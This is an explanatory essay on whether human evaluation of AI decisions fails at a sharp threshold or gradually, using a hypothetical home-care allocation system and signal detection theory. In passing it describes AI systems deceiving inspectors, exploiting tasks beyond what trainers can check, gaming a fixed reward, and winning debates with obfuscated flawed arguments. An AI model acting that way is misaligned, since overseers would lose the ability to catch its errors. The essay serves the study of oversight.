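# Does human ability to evaluate AI decisions fail at a sharp threshold or by degrees?

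## What does it mean to say that people cannot evaluate an AI's decision?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system decides and step in when a decision is wrong or harmful. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide it into monitoring and intervening, and note that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Oversight works only if the overseer can tell a good decision from a bad one. Researchers disagree about how that ability fails as decisions become harder, faster and more numerous. Some expect a definite point past which human approval is worth little, while others expect a gradual decline that depends on who is judging, what they are judging, and how much time and help they have. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about wording, because "people cannot evaluate this decision"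 can mean several things.

### An AI that allocates home care

Suppose a county has 2,000 elderly residents who need help at home, and money for 14,000 hours of care a week. An AI system reads each resident's file and proposes a weekly number of hours. A caseworker approves or rejects each proposal.

The county is invented, but governments already use simpler software in a similar way. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set home-care hours for about 8,000 disabled people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Nurses had previously set the hours (Associated Press, 2018). Australia has a tool that sorts older people into funding levels. The national audit office, ANAO, describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm in *Aged care single assessment system*.

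A caseworker might have any of four abilities that are easy to confuse: producing a good allocation, understanding how the system arrived at one, judging whether it is good, and stopping a bad one before it takes effect. A caseworker who could never divide 14,000 hours among 2,000 people may still see at once that two hours a week is too little for a man who cannot get out of bed. She may also follow every step of a scoring formula and still be unsure whether the result is good, because a transparent formula can give weight to the wrong things.

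Being able to judge a decision is also different from being able to stop it. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in October 2026 that aged-care assessors have no legal authority to replace the tool's result, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. David Pocock, an independent senator, had already asked health officials what the assessors were for, as The Medical Republic reported in *What are human assessors good for*. In the opposite case, a judge ordered Arkansas in 2018 to stop using its formula because the state had not given adequate public notice. The order did not depend on whether 8,000 people were getting the right hours.

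The claim that people cannot evaluate AI decisions is about their judgement, but from the outside a failure of judgement can look just like another failure of oversight. Gaube and colleagues list what an overseer needs to act well: the relevant information must be available, she must notice it and interpret it correctly, and she must have the authority and a practicable way to intervene. If a bad allocation goes through because the file left out a recent stroke, that doesn't show whether the caseworker could have judged it correctly with the full file.

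### Scoring a reviewer without an answer key

Suppose five hours remain in the county's budget and two residents could use them. One is a widow of 88 who lives alone and has fallen twice. The other is a man of 79 whose daughter has cut her working week to look after him. Good data might show the chance of another fall and the wages the daughter has lost, but not how much a broken hip counts against a lost income, or whether a family's willingness to help should reduce its claim on the county. This is a value-laden choice, meaning one that trades goods, harms or claims against each other, so that facts alone do not settle it.

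Real programmes settle such questions in different ways. In *Calculated Need*, Osman, Paul and Weil compare the rules that five US jurisdictions use to decide who qualifies for Medicaid home care. They point out that a person who qualifies in New Jersey might not qualify after moving to Washington, DC. They write for an advocacy group that wants universal home care, but the rules differ regardless of that aim.

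Evaluability here means how reliably a given person, with given time and tools, can tell a good decision from a bad one. Measuring it requires a reference judgement, which is the verdict on whether a decision was in fact good that a researcher uses to score a reviewer. In arithmetic, the reference judgement is an answer key. A value-laden choice has no answer key, so the researcher must first pick a standard. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that nobody can measure how well overseers detect unfair outputs without first choosing what counts as unfair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses their example of a hiring system that selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male ones. With ten candidates of each sex, that is three women and four men. The ratio is numerical evidence of unfairness, but a reasonable overseer could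 attribute a difference of one person to chance. It is also unclear whether the overseer has to accept the system provider's standard or may apply her own.

Researchers have three common substitutes for the missing key, and all of them leak.

The most familiar standard for checking a decision is a panel of experts, but experts often disagree. *Practice variation among home care nurses* (Brabers, de Groot and Groenewegen, 2019) cites a Dutch study in which nurses read the same case and set anything from 4 to 13 hours of care a week. *Examining Care Assessment Scores of Community-Dwelling Adults in Flanders, Belgium* also reports significant variation between assessors. A panel can average such answers, but the result will depend a good deal on who is on the panel. Pooling does help to some extent. In *DECODE* (2026), experts labelled what the internal features of a neural network respond to,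 and their combined labels were better than any one expert's. However, their disagreements clustered on boundary cases, which are the cases a researcher most needs in order to find where a reviewer's ability fails.

A second substitute is the reviewer's own considered view, after ample time or on repeated occasions, but people do not always give the same answer to the same question. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked participants to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and included the same six pairs twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to an identical pair changed about 6–20% of the time. They changed least when seven of the eight listed features favoured one patient, and more when the features were evenly split. The later answer was not always wiser, since some participants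 came to use fewer considerations over time and others seemed to vary at random. The sessions spanned two weeks at most, so the study does not show what long reflection would do.

That instability can make a reviewer's score fall as cases get harder, even if her judgement has not changed. Suppose the reference judgement is a single answer that departs from the person's usual view in 6% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones. A reviewer who always gave the usual view would score 94% on the easy cases and 80% on the hard ones.

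The remaining substitute is to plant errors. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for scientific work: establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy, introduce one known change, and see whether the reviewer finds it. In the county, this would catch a caseworker who misses a swapped file or a wrong total. It can also test some value judgments. If two residents are alike except that one is frailer, an allocation that gives the frailer one fewer hours is wrong on almost any view. But that test works only because no other consideration favors the less frail resident. The choice between the widow and the man with the daughter has no verified right answer to alter, so a caseworker who finds every planted error may still be unable to evaluate that decision.

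Disagreement between evaluators is hard to interpret. When one nurse sets 4 hours and another 13, one of them may have missed something in the case, or both figures may be defensible. Brabers and colleagues warn against treating variation as good or bad in itself, since some of it may come from nurses fitting care to the patient. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which compared ways of grading AI customer-service agents, points out that disagreement statistics cannot show which verdict is correct. Its human annotators had trouble agreeing on whether an agent had followed policy, even with the same policy document in front of them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a related worry about methods that split a hard question into small ones for people to judge. These methods have assumed that one person can answer each part clearly and correctly, but experts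 are likely to keep disagreeing on some parts.

People can still evaluate value-laden decisions. Nurses who disagree over whether to allocate 4 hours or 13 would presumably all reject zero. A sensible test therefore measures whether a caseworker can tell defensible allocations from indefensible ones, and its designers state in advance who set the range of defensible answers. Such a test cannot count a caseworker as wrong for choosing a different allocation within that range.

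### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Scoring a reviewer against a reference judgement takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of bad allocations that she rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of good allocations that she rejects. A bad allocation that she approves is a miss, and if she never finds out, it is a silent failure.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity: how well the reviewer separates good from bad, apart from any general leaning towards approval. The usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"):

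d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes about 0.84. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds apart (*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, 2023). The table shows five hypothetical caseworkers who each review 100 bad allocations and 100 good ones.

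| Caseworker | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Verdicts correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Suspicious, but cannot tell good from bad | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Discerning | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.7 |
| Discerning, but reluctant to reject | 50% | 5% | 72.5% | 1.6 |

The top three caseworkers score at chance level, which is what a person would score without looking at the files. The suspicious caseworker catches as many bad allocations as the discerning one, so she would look just as good if we counted only catches. The bottom two are almost equally good at telling good allocations from bad, and differ mainly in how much doubt they need before they reject one.

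The share of correct verdicts is, on its own, a poor measure of a caseworker's ability to evaluate allocations, because it also depends on how common bad allocations are. If 5% of allocations were bad, the caseworker who approves everything would be right 95% of the time, and the discerning caseworker, with the rates in the table, would be right 80%.

Sensitivity is also an incomplete measure. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which AI models did the overseeing, gives an example with a 99% hit rate and a 58% false alarm rate. The resulting d′ is about 2.1, better than anyone in the table, yet an overseer who rejected more than half of all good allocations would bring the county's work to a halt. The study also counts separately the hits in which the overseer named the actual fault, since a suspicious overseer will reject some bad decisions by accident. Studies also define a hit differently.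 *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the word for accepting correct advice, while *Beyond Accuracy* uses it for rejecting an error. The d′ is the same under either definition, but the raw rates are not comparable.

Professionals' sensitivity can be close to zero on a value-laden matter. In an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany, Escobar-Planas and Hupont found that participants were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from a fair one.

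### The evaluability frontier, and four meanings of "sharp"

A caseworker's sensitivity varies from file to file. Suppose that half of the allocations are bad, and that she gives the right verdict 95% of the time when a file contains one conflict between considerations, and five percentage points less often for each further conflict. She can then handle files with up to four conflicts if the county requires 80% accuracy, or up to two if it requires 90%. If spending an afternoon and making a home visit for each file added ten points to her accuracy, she could handle up to six conflicts at the 80% standard.

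The evaluability frontier is the hardest set of decisions that a given reviewer can judge to a stated reliability within a stated budget. It depends on the person, the task, the time and the tools, and has no definite value until these are specified. The example also shows that the frontier can be an exact number even when the reviewer's accuracy declines gradually, because the frontier is the point where her accuracy meets the county's standard.

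The difficulty of a case varies with the person judging it. Keswani and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature of a patient, and counted a pair of patients as hard to choose between when the weighted differences nearly cancelled out. A pair can be easy for someone who cares only about years on the waiting list but hard for someone who also cares about the patients' children. Evaluation also depends on the time and tools available. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes expertise, human labour and monitoring tools in "oversight capacity", and adds that organisations may leave capacity unused because of cost or negligence.

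The phrase "sharp limit" has at least four meanings, which the example of a caseworker with limited time for each file can illustrate. The strictest is a threshold, a point on a scale at which evaluability drops suddenly. The caseworker gives the right verdict 90% of the time when she has more than four minutes, and 55% of the time when she has less. The phrase can also mean a steep but continuous fall, in which her accuracy slides from 90% to 55% as her time shrinks from five minutes to three. This is still a gradient, meaning a continuous decline in which no single point is special. A study that tested only two minutes and ten minutes would get the same result in either case, so telling them apart takes closely spaced measurements and suitable statistical tests.

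A limit can also be sharp because somebody set it. The county might require caseworkers to spend at least ten minutes on every file, even though they do about as well with nine. Breaking the rule may have legal consequences, but the limit is the county's decision and isn't evidence that judgement gets sharply worse below ten minutes. Medicaid eligibility works the same way. People's need for care varies by degrees, and New Jersey and Washington set the cutoff at different points.

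Finally, a small change in accuracy can have abrupt consequences. Suppose the caseworkers handle 1,000 files a week and an appeals office can correct 50 wrong decisions a week. The office keeps up at an error rate of 4.9%, but at 5.1% it falls behind by one case a week and the backlog keeps growing. A county official who saw only the backlog might well conclude that the caseworkers' judgement had suddenly failed, although their error rate had risen by only 0.2 percentage points.

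## Why do some researchers expect a point of failure and others a moving frontier?

Most writing on this question comes from people who train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training adjusts the model to earn higher ratings. If raters approve bad answers, the model learns to produce more of them, whereas a caseworker who approves a bad allocation affects only that allocation. Researchers therefore want to know how long human ratings will stay good enough to train on.

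### The case for a point of failure

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argues that current methods such as RLHF will not carry over to such systems, because these methods rely on people's ability to supervise AI and people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *The research problem* gives the example of a future system that proposes a million lines of extremely complicated code in a programming language it invented.

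Probably nobody could review that program unaided. But it is an extreme case, so it doesn't show whether reviewers' judgement would fail suddenly at a particular length or decline gradually as programs got longer.

*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) plots the difficulty of tasks against AI progress. As AI improves, it takes on harder tasks, but the difficulty that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. RLHF starts to fail around the point where the AI's tasks exceed that limit. This point is definite even if people's judgement declines gradually as tasks get harder. The argument requires only that the human limit stays fixed or rises more slowly than the difficulty of the AI's tasks.

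Leike spent most of the talk on ways to raise h. He relied on the principle that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. For example, a programmer who could not find a bug in a large program can often confirm one that an AI assistant points out. He imagined tasks arranged in levels. People can evaluate level-one tasks alone. They can evaluate level-two tasks with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, and so on upwards. He acknowledged that the weak part of this scheme is knowing when to trust the assistant, since people cannot directly check its work on the higher levels. A model might also recognise that a task lay above the level its trainers could check, and exploit that.

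Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a more radical argument, that what makes an AI's plan useful also makes it impossible to check. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he considers plans that would let people prevent a catastrophe they could not otherwise prevent. Such a plan is valuable because the AI knows, and people do not, that its steps lead to the result they want. Without that knowledge, people cannot work out all the plan's consequences. If they could, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner and still cannot tell why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics that nobody yet knows. He adds that an AI that understood its situation could choose its outputs to deceive whoever inspected them.

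One answer is that a reviewer can often judge a result without understanding how it came about. The visitor from the thirteenth century could feel that the air was cold, and Leike makes a similar point about chess, where anyone can see who won. This works only if the reviewer can wait for the outcome and survive a bad one, but Yudkowsky is writing about plans that people would have to judge before they took effect. Mistakes in most home-care allocations are easier to correct. If a resident gets too few hours, a caseworker can notice after a month and raise them, although the resident may have broken a hip by then.

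Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, shares this expectation. He told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that he expects a "phase shift" between human-level AI and superintelligence, and that things could change very suddenly because people would no longer understand what the systems were doing. The interviewer, Tom Reed, asked why he believes this when superhuman Go programs have done no great harm. Irving replied that a Go program trained against one opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. Similarly, a model trained for long enough against a fixed reward becomes good at earning the reward and bad at the real task.

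The Go example supports a real worry about human judgment failing, but not specifically about it failing suddenly. The gap between pleasing the judge and doing the task well can widen steadily with training, and it can develop with a judge of any strength. Irving himself called human-level skill a "fuzzy boundary". His better argument is that what developers know about training comes from models that are still below human level in many ways. That is a good reason to be unsure what will happen with more capable models, but it isn't evidence for either a sudden or a gradual decline.

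Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, define a point of failure more exactly than anyone else here. Their subject is benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models. They define the "post-comprehension regime" as the situation in which current ways of benchmarking cannot measure any significant improvement in the best models. In that regime at least one of four conditions holds:

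- People cannot reliably write questions hard enough for the best models.
- People have no verified answers, and cannot practically check an answer that a model supplies.
- People cannot feasibly evaluate an answer as a whole.
- Difficulty ratings lose their meaning, because people cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

Marro and colleagues think tools can postpone the point of failure but not prevent it. Someone has to operate each tool, interpret its output and trust it, and Marro and colleagues expect that burden to exceed human capacity as solutions grow longer. They are also sceptical of formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They argue that if an AI writes a formal proof too long to read, people still have to trust the AI.

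That last objection goes too far. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a case in 2026 in which an automated research system proved a conjecture in quantum computing and the proof checker Lean accepted the proof. A mathematician who relies on that proof has to trust Lean and read the statement of the theorem, but she doesn't have to check the thousands of steps herself. Marro and colleagues' other objection, that the specification may be wrong, is harder to answer, and it is the one that matters for value-laden choices, where somebody must first choose the standard of fairness.

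### The case for a moving frontier

Scalable oversight means techniques for assessing whether an AI's action is good that keep working when the AI is very smart and knowledgeable. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, says these techniques are needed mainly because AI systems take a great many actions. A person could eventually understand any one of them after enough investigation, but people can't investigate every action that thoroughly. Researchers usually explain the need for scalable oversight with a single action too subtle for any human to understand. Shlegeris accepts that such actions are part of the problem, but he thinks they are less common and less central.

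An organisation in this position has to choose how much to spend on reviewing each action, and that determines how subtle a problem its reviewers can catch. Suppose the county's caseworkers have 500 hours to review 2,000 allocations, or 15 minutes each. In 15 minutes they catch 60% of the bad ones, and with a four-hour home visit they would catch 95%. They can judge nearly all of the allocations, but they have time for only 125 home visits. If a new tool let them catch 80% in 15 minutes, the county would get better oversight for the same money. Shlegeris describes the goal as pushing out the Pareto frontier of quality against cost, which is the best quality reviewers can achieve at each level of spending.

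Another reason he expects cost to be the binding limit is that he thinks much of the risk comes from early transformative models that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would get past reviewers who spent the project's whole budget evaluating it, but very plausible that it would get past reviewers working within a practical budget.

Shlegeris concedes that the distinction between "too expensive" and "impossible" stops mattering for arbitrarily subtle actions. Some would cost more to review than the entire AI project, so it makes no difference whether people could have understood them with unlimited money (a question that Paul Christiano's idea of universality bears on). But he denies that the first dangerous actions will be too expensive to review.

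He also distinguishes two ways a review process can fall short even when each judgement is good enough. Its throughput may be too low, so that the money runs out before reviewers have judged enough actions, or its latency may be too high, so that judgements arrive late. An AI agent that must wait for approval gets less done, and training that continues while the model is in use works less well when ratings lag. In the county, more caseworkers would solve a shortage of throughput, but they would not necessarily help a man who leaves hospital on Friday if every home visit takes until Tuesday to arrange.

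In the comments, one reader asked what it would mean to understand an action, and whether anyone could understand a maze-solving AI's left turn without understanding its whole plan. The reply gave the example of an AI that changes some software. To rate the change and decide whether it does harm, for instance by adding a security hole, a reviewer needs to know what the change was for and how parts of the program work. For the maze, it is probably enough to see where the AI ends up and how long it took. The reader then suggested that the claim was about people understanding each subproblem and its solution. The reply was that a reviewer needs to know only how good the given answer is, not what the best answer is.

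Another commenter, who co-wrote mathematical work on debate between AI systems, endorsed the quantitative picture but said that "obfuscated arguments" complicate it. Irving told 80,000 Hours that in experiments at OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. One winning strategy was to give a long, plausible argument with a flaw that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could say only that the argument probably had a flaw, and the dishonest one could ask where it was. Irving said that researchers still have no good solution. More time might help people find the flaw, but nobody can say in advance how much would be enough.

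*Can we safely automate alignment research*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, also supports a graded view. Carlsmith ranks kinds of research by how well people can evaluate them. Tasks where success is a number that goes up are the easiest. Experimental work on AI safety is harder, but it resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Conceptual work is harder still, because people check it mainly by thinking about it, which he considers a comparatively weak test. On this account, even one reviewer facing one AI would lose the ability to judge its work in some fields well before others.

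Shlegeris asked for research on how oversight quality changes with the resources people put into it, and on whether developers should buy many cheap ratings or a few expensive ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) addressed the second question in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. The first has received little study. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no known literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output. The moving frontier is plausible, but its supporters have not yet measured how oversight quality changes with resources for the work they most care about.

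### Checking one alleged error at a time

Marro and colleagues seem to expect a point of failure, but their proposed method still relies on human judgment. People may be unable to confirm that a 50-page proof is right, but they can often easily check one step that somebody says is wrong. Marro and colleagues call a domain "witness-admitting" if wrong answers have witnesses, which are objects that prove there is an error and that a person can verify from a short excerpt of the answer. Examples include a counterexample to a claimed result and a test that a program fails.

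Marro and colleagues have one AI model answer a question and another look for errors. The two may debate an alleged error, and a panel of other models then votes on it. If the panel is not unanimous, a person upholds the claim, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. An answer counts as correct if no critic shows it to be wrong within the budget. This is a weaker guarantee than verification, as the researchers say, because an answer can survive scrutiny and still be wrong.

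Marro and colleagues tried this on mathematics with eight models and 2,464 pairs of questions and answers. The panels sent only 44 disputed claims about those answers to people. The researchers also used AI models as the final adjudicator, to test what happens when the judge is much weaker than the systems it judges. Even GPT-3.5, by far the weakest at answering the questions, produced nearly the same ranking of models as the human adjudicators. Finding errors was also easier than avoiding them. The models' critiques agreed with a stronger model's verdicts 88–96% of the time, while their accuracy in answering the questions ranged from 16% to 99%.

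For local claims in mathematics, judgement seems to decline only slightly as the capability gap widens, and these results show no sign of a threshold. They do not cover errors that every critic misses, because those errors never reach an adjudicator. Marro and colleagues looked for such errors by counting pairs of surviving answers to the same question that contradicted each other, since at least one answer in each such pair must be wrong. They found 160 contradictions in 3,779 pairs, and almost none between the strongest models. This is encouraging, but two models that make the same mistake do not contradict each other, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that models with shared training data and methods are likely to make correlated errors.

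So in the post-comprehension regime, people can no longer judge whole answers, but they can still judge particular objections. Any one of the four conditions is enough to start the regime, and they could arrive at different times in different fields. Two of them, "cannot practically verify" and "infeasible", depend partly on the resources verification takes, and the verifier in Marro and colleagues' formal definition has an explicit budget. On this point, their view is close to Shlegeris's.

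It is less clear whether value-laden choices have witnesses. Marro and colleagues say that subjective evaluation lacks the required structure, and they leave ethical reasoning and policy analysis as open questions. The home-care example suggests that only some of these choices do. If an allocation rests on a file that omits a recent stroke, the hospital letter is a witness. If the county guarantees a bedridden resident at least ten hours and the AI proposes two, the rule and the proposal together are a witness. If two residents differ only in frailty and the frailer one gets less care, their files can be enough to show an inconsistency.

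The choice between the widow who has fallen twice and the man whose daughter cares for him is different. A critic might object that the AI ignored the daughter's lost wages, and a caseworker could confirm that it did, but this wouldn't establish that considering them should have changed the result. Marro and colleagues require an adjudicator never to uphold an invalid objection. Here two careful caseworkers could disagree about whether the objection is valid without either making a demonstrable mistake.

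Some faults also do not appear in any short excerpt. Each of the 2,000 allocations could be defensible on its own while the whole set moves hours away from people who live with relatives. A critic could produce a table of averages, but the caseworker would still have to judge the pattern and the county's priorities. Gaube and colleagues count judgements about justice and fairness among the tasks of human oversight, so an overseer who checked only local errors would be doing only part of the job. Leike hoped that machines would eventually do the intellectual labour of evaluation and leave people to express their preferences, but he thought even expressing preferences was very hard in complex settings. He also doubted that society has a good way to tell which economic policies are good.

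### The slope, the budget and the warning

Once their definitions are clear, both camps agree that people cannot evaluate some conceivable decisions and that assistance can extend what people can judge. They still disagree about how steeply the ability to evaluate decisions declines, whether practical budgets or human ability will be the first limit, and whether anyone will notice the decline.

Neither side has published a curve showing how well people judge AI decisions as those decisions get harder, and some views fit neither camp. In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from around the start of 2026, Leike wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what models produce. Once they no longer could, he expected their work to feel like improving a score on a test they could neither look at nor fully trust. But he also thought the path to an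 AI as good as people at safety research looked "pretty continuous", which would let developers adapt their safeguards step by step.

Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear at about the same time, after a sharp gain in AI capability. This claim is about how AI will change, and it is compatible with human judgement declining gradually as the work gets harder. Suppose a reviewer loses two percentage points of accuracy for each step in difficulty. If the AI's work gets one step harder each year, she has time to find help. If a new model makes it 15 steps harder overnight, she loses 30 points at once. Clark also describes the limit in terms of speed, defining the "singularity" as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them.

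People disagree about budgets partly because they have different AI systems in mind. OpenAI's announcement concerned systems much smarter than people, while Shlegeris wrote about systems only somewhat smarter. If years separate the two, money and better tools can improve review a lot in the meantime. Irving thinks superintelligence is most likely two to three years away, which would leave little time for improved review to matter. What an organisation should do also depends on whether more time would help its reviewers. If the county's caseworkers lack time, the county can hire more of them or review fewer decisions more carefully. If no amount of time would help, it has to decide whether to let the AI make those decisions at all.

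Whether anyone notices the failure may matter more than whether it is sudden or gradual, because a slow decline helps only if somebody sees it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which Irving co-wrote, contrasts two outcomes. In one, researchers fail to find a way to make the next model safe, and they know it. In the other, they release the model after a convincing safety assessment that contains an error nobody noticed. A reason to expect the second, according to the paper, is that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves those they are least likely to catch.

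This can make oversight look better while it gets worse. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 allocations are bad and caseworkers catch 80 of them. After an update, only 50 are bad, but they are subtler, and caseworkers catch 20. Rejections have fallen from 80 to 20, which looks like progress, but the number of bad allocations caseworkers miss has risen from 20 to 30.

Leike is more hopeful in his essay because he thinks people can still read the work of an AI researcher at their own level. Jacob Pfau, another of the paper's authors, replied in a comment that a model makes small judgement calls throughout its research, such as what to plot or which patterns to mention, and that nobody has the resources to double-check them all. His objection is largely about this lack of resources, although he shares the other camp's worry about failure without warning.

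Regular tests could provide some warning. In his 2023 talk, Leike proposed planting subtle flaws in real AI answers and comparing how well reviewers find them with and without an AI assistant. A falling detection rate would reveal a decline that rejection counts do not show. An audience member pointed out that reviewers might learn to spot the tampering instead of the flaw. The planted flaws also have to resemble the mistakes AI systems make, some of which are strange. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a hypothetical research agent that names a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which tells the model being tested what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a tester who planted only typical human errors would not find out how often reviewers miss it.

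## How could data tell a threshold from a gradient?

Psychologists have argued over the same question about the senses. In 1860 Gustav Fechner published methods for finding the weakest light or sound a person can detect. They were based on the idea of a sensory threshold, meaning that a person perceives any stimulus above a certain strength and is unaffected by any stimulus below it. This view dominated the field until the 1950s, according to the National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias*. John Swets challenged it in *Science* with *Is There a Sensory Threshold?* (1961), and the test he used also works for people who review AI decisions.

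### A straight line or a curve

The test compares a person's hit rate with her false alarm rate as she becomes more or less willing to say yes. Suppose a caseworker either sees what is wrong with a bad allocation or sees nothing. She sees the fault in 60% of bad allocations, and never imagines one in a good allocation. If she rejects only when she is sure, her hit rate is 60% and her false alarm rate is zero. If her manager then asks her to be stricter, she can only reject some of the remaining files at random, because they all look the same to her. Suppose she rejects a fifth of them. Her false alarm rate rises to 20%, and her hit rate rises to 68%, because she happens to reject a fifth of the bad allocations she had missed. In general:

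hit rate = p + (1 − p) × false alarm rate

Here p is the share of faults she really sees. On a graph of hits against false alarms, this equation is a straight line.

Now suppose her evidence is graded. Each file makes her uneasy to some degree, bad allocations make her more uneasy on average, and she rejects a file when her unease passes a level she chooses. As she lowers that level, she gains many hits at first and fewer later, so the graph bends. Psychologists call this graph a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The table compares the two kinds of evidence, with d′ at about 1.3 for the graded kind.

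| False alarm rate | Hit rate, all-or-nothing evidence | Hit rate, graded evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 37% |
| 20% | 68% | 68% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% |

At a false alarm rate of 20% the results are identical, so a study that records only one pair of rates for each reviewer cannot tell the two apart.

When experimenters measured several pairs, they got the curve. Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, reported the same curve for tasks as different as memory tests, lie detection, weather forecasting and medical diagnosis. He also showed that some common ways of scoring people implicitly assume a threshold. Percentage correct is one, because all the pairs of rates that give the same percentage lie on a straight line.

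Later work found that people can use both kinds of evidence. Aly and Yonelinas (2012), in *Bridging Consciousness and Cognition in Memory and Perception*, asked people whether two images were the same and how sure they were. Graded evidence alone explained the answers about simple lines shown briefly. With buildings, faces and abstract patterns, people also seemed to simply see the difference in about a third of the pairs that differed. This all-or-nothing evidence contributed more when the researchers had added or removed one feature, and graded evidence contributed more when they had slightly stretched or shrunk the whole image.

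In another of their experiments, 20 people saw each pair ten times and rated their confidence after each viewing. When a single feature differed, confidence jumped to certainty in 67% of trials and rose gradually in 6%. When the whole image differed, it jumped to certainty in 56% and rose gradually in 25%.

Reviewing home care might work similarly. A caseworker may suddenly notice that a hospital letter is missing, but gradually come to feel that an allocation is a little stingy. If so, a study that planted obvious errors would find more all-or-nothing judgement than a study of value-laden choices. This is only an analogy, because comparing images is very different from weighing a fall against a lost income.

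Swets's test also can't show whether a reviewer's ability drops suddenly as files get harder. It shows only whether her evidence about a file comes in steps. A caseworker with all-or-nothing evidence might see 60% of the faults in simple files, 58% in slightly harder ones, and gradually fewer as difficulty increases. Another with graded evidence might have a d′ of 1.8 on files with up to four conflicts and zero on files with five. To find a threshold in reviewers' ability, researchers have to measure sensitivity at many levels of difficulty.

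### Confidence ratings for AI decisions

The county could run Swets's test by asking caseworkers to rate each allocation on a seven-point scale from "certainly bad" to "certainly good". An analyst would first count only "certainly bad" as a rejection, then the two lowest ratings, and so on. Each cutoff gives one pair of rates, so seven ratings give six points on the graph. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes this method for airport screening, along with alternatives such as changing the rewards for hits and the penalties for false alarms.

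Ratings are easy to collect, but *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* explains that the analyst has to assume people apply the same kind of rule when they rate their confidence as when they answer yes or no. A caseworker who has plainly seen a fault may still tick "probably bad" because she dislikes using the ends of a scale. Her plotted points would then curve even though her evidence was all-or-nothing. *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition* also warns against relying on the shape of the curve alone. A careful study would therefore check the ratings against what caseworkers do when the rewards change.

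No published study appears to have compared the line with the curve for people reviewing AI decisions. The closest is *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces from commercial face recognition algorithms. Each person rated 12 pairs on a seven-point scale, without seeing the algorithm's verdict. In nine of the pairs, an algorithm had wrongly matched two different people. The researchers sorted these errors into three levels by how strict the algorithm's setting could be before it stopped making the mistake.

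Sensitivity was 1.81 at the lowest level, 1.70 at the middle one and 1.24 at the highest. The share of false matches that people accepted rose from 8.5% to 21%. The researchers drew ROC curves for all three levels but assumed that the evidence was graded and followed a bell curve. Someone could probably test that assumption with their ratings.

Sensitivity fell about four times as much in the second step as in the first, but this could reflect either a threshold or a gradient, because a smooth curve can easily pass through three points. The levels are evenly spaced on the algorithm's scale, where each is ten times stricter than the one before, but they may not be evenly spaced in how hard people find them.

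Face matching has known correct answers, but it involves little reasoning. Judging whether an argument is valid is closer to reviewing an AI's reasons. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* pools ROC data from people making such judgments and finds that a linear model and a signal detection model lead to quite different interpretations of the same answers. Langer and colleagues have proposed signal detection theory as a framework for human oversight in general, but that doesn't establish which shape the data will have.

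### How steep is a threshold?

Item response theory, which test designers use to score exams, describes how a person's success depends on the difficulty of a question. Its standard formula is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the slope, which sets how quickly P falls as items get harder. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. Work on "oversight scaling laws" uses related curves to describe how well oversight works as the capability gap grows.

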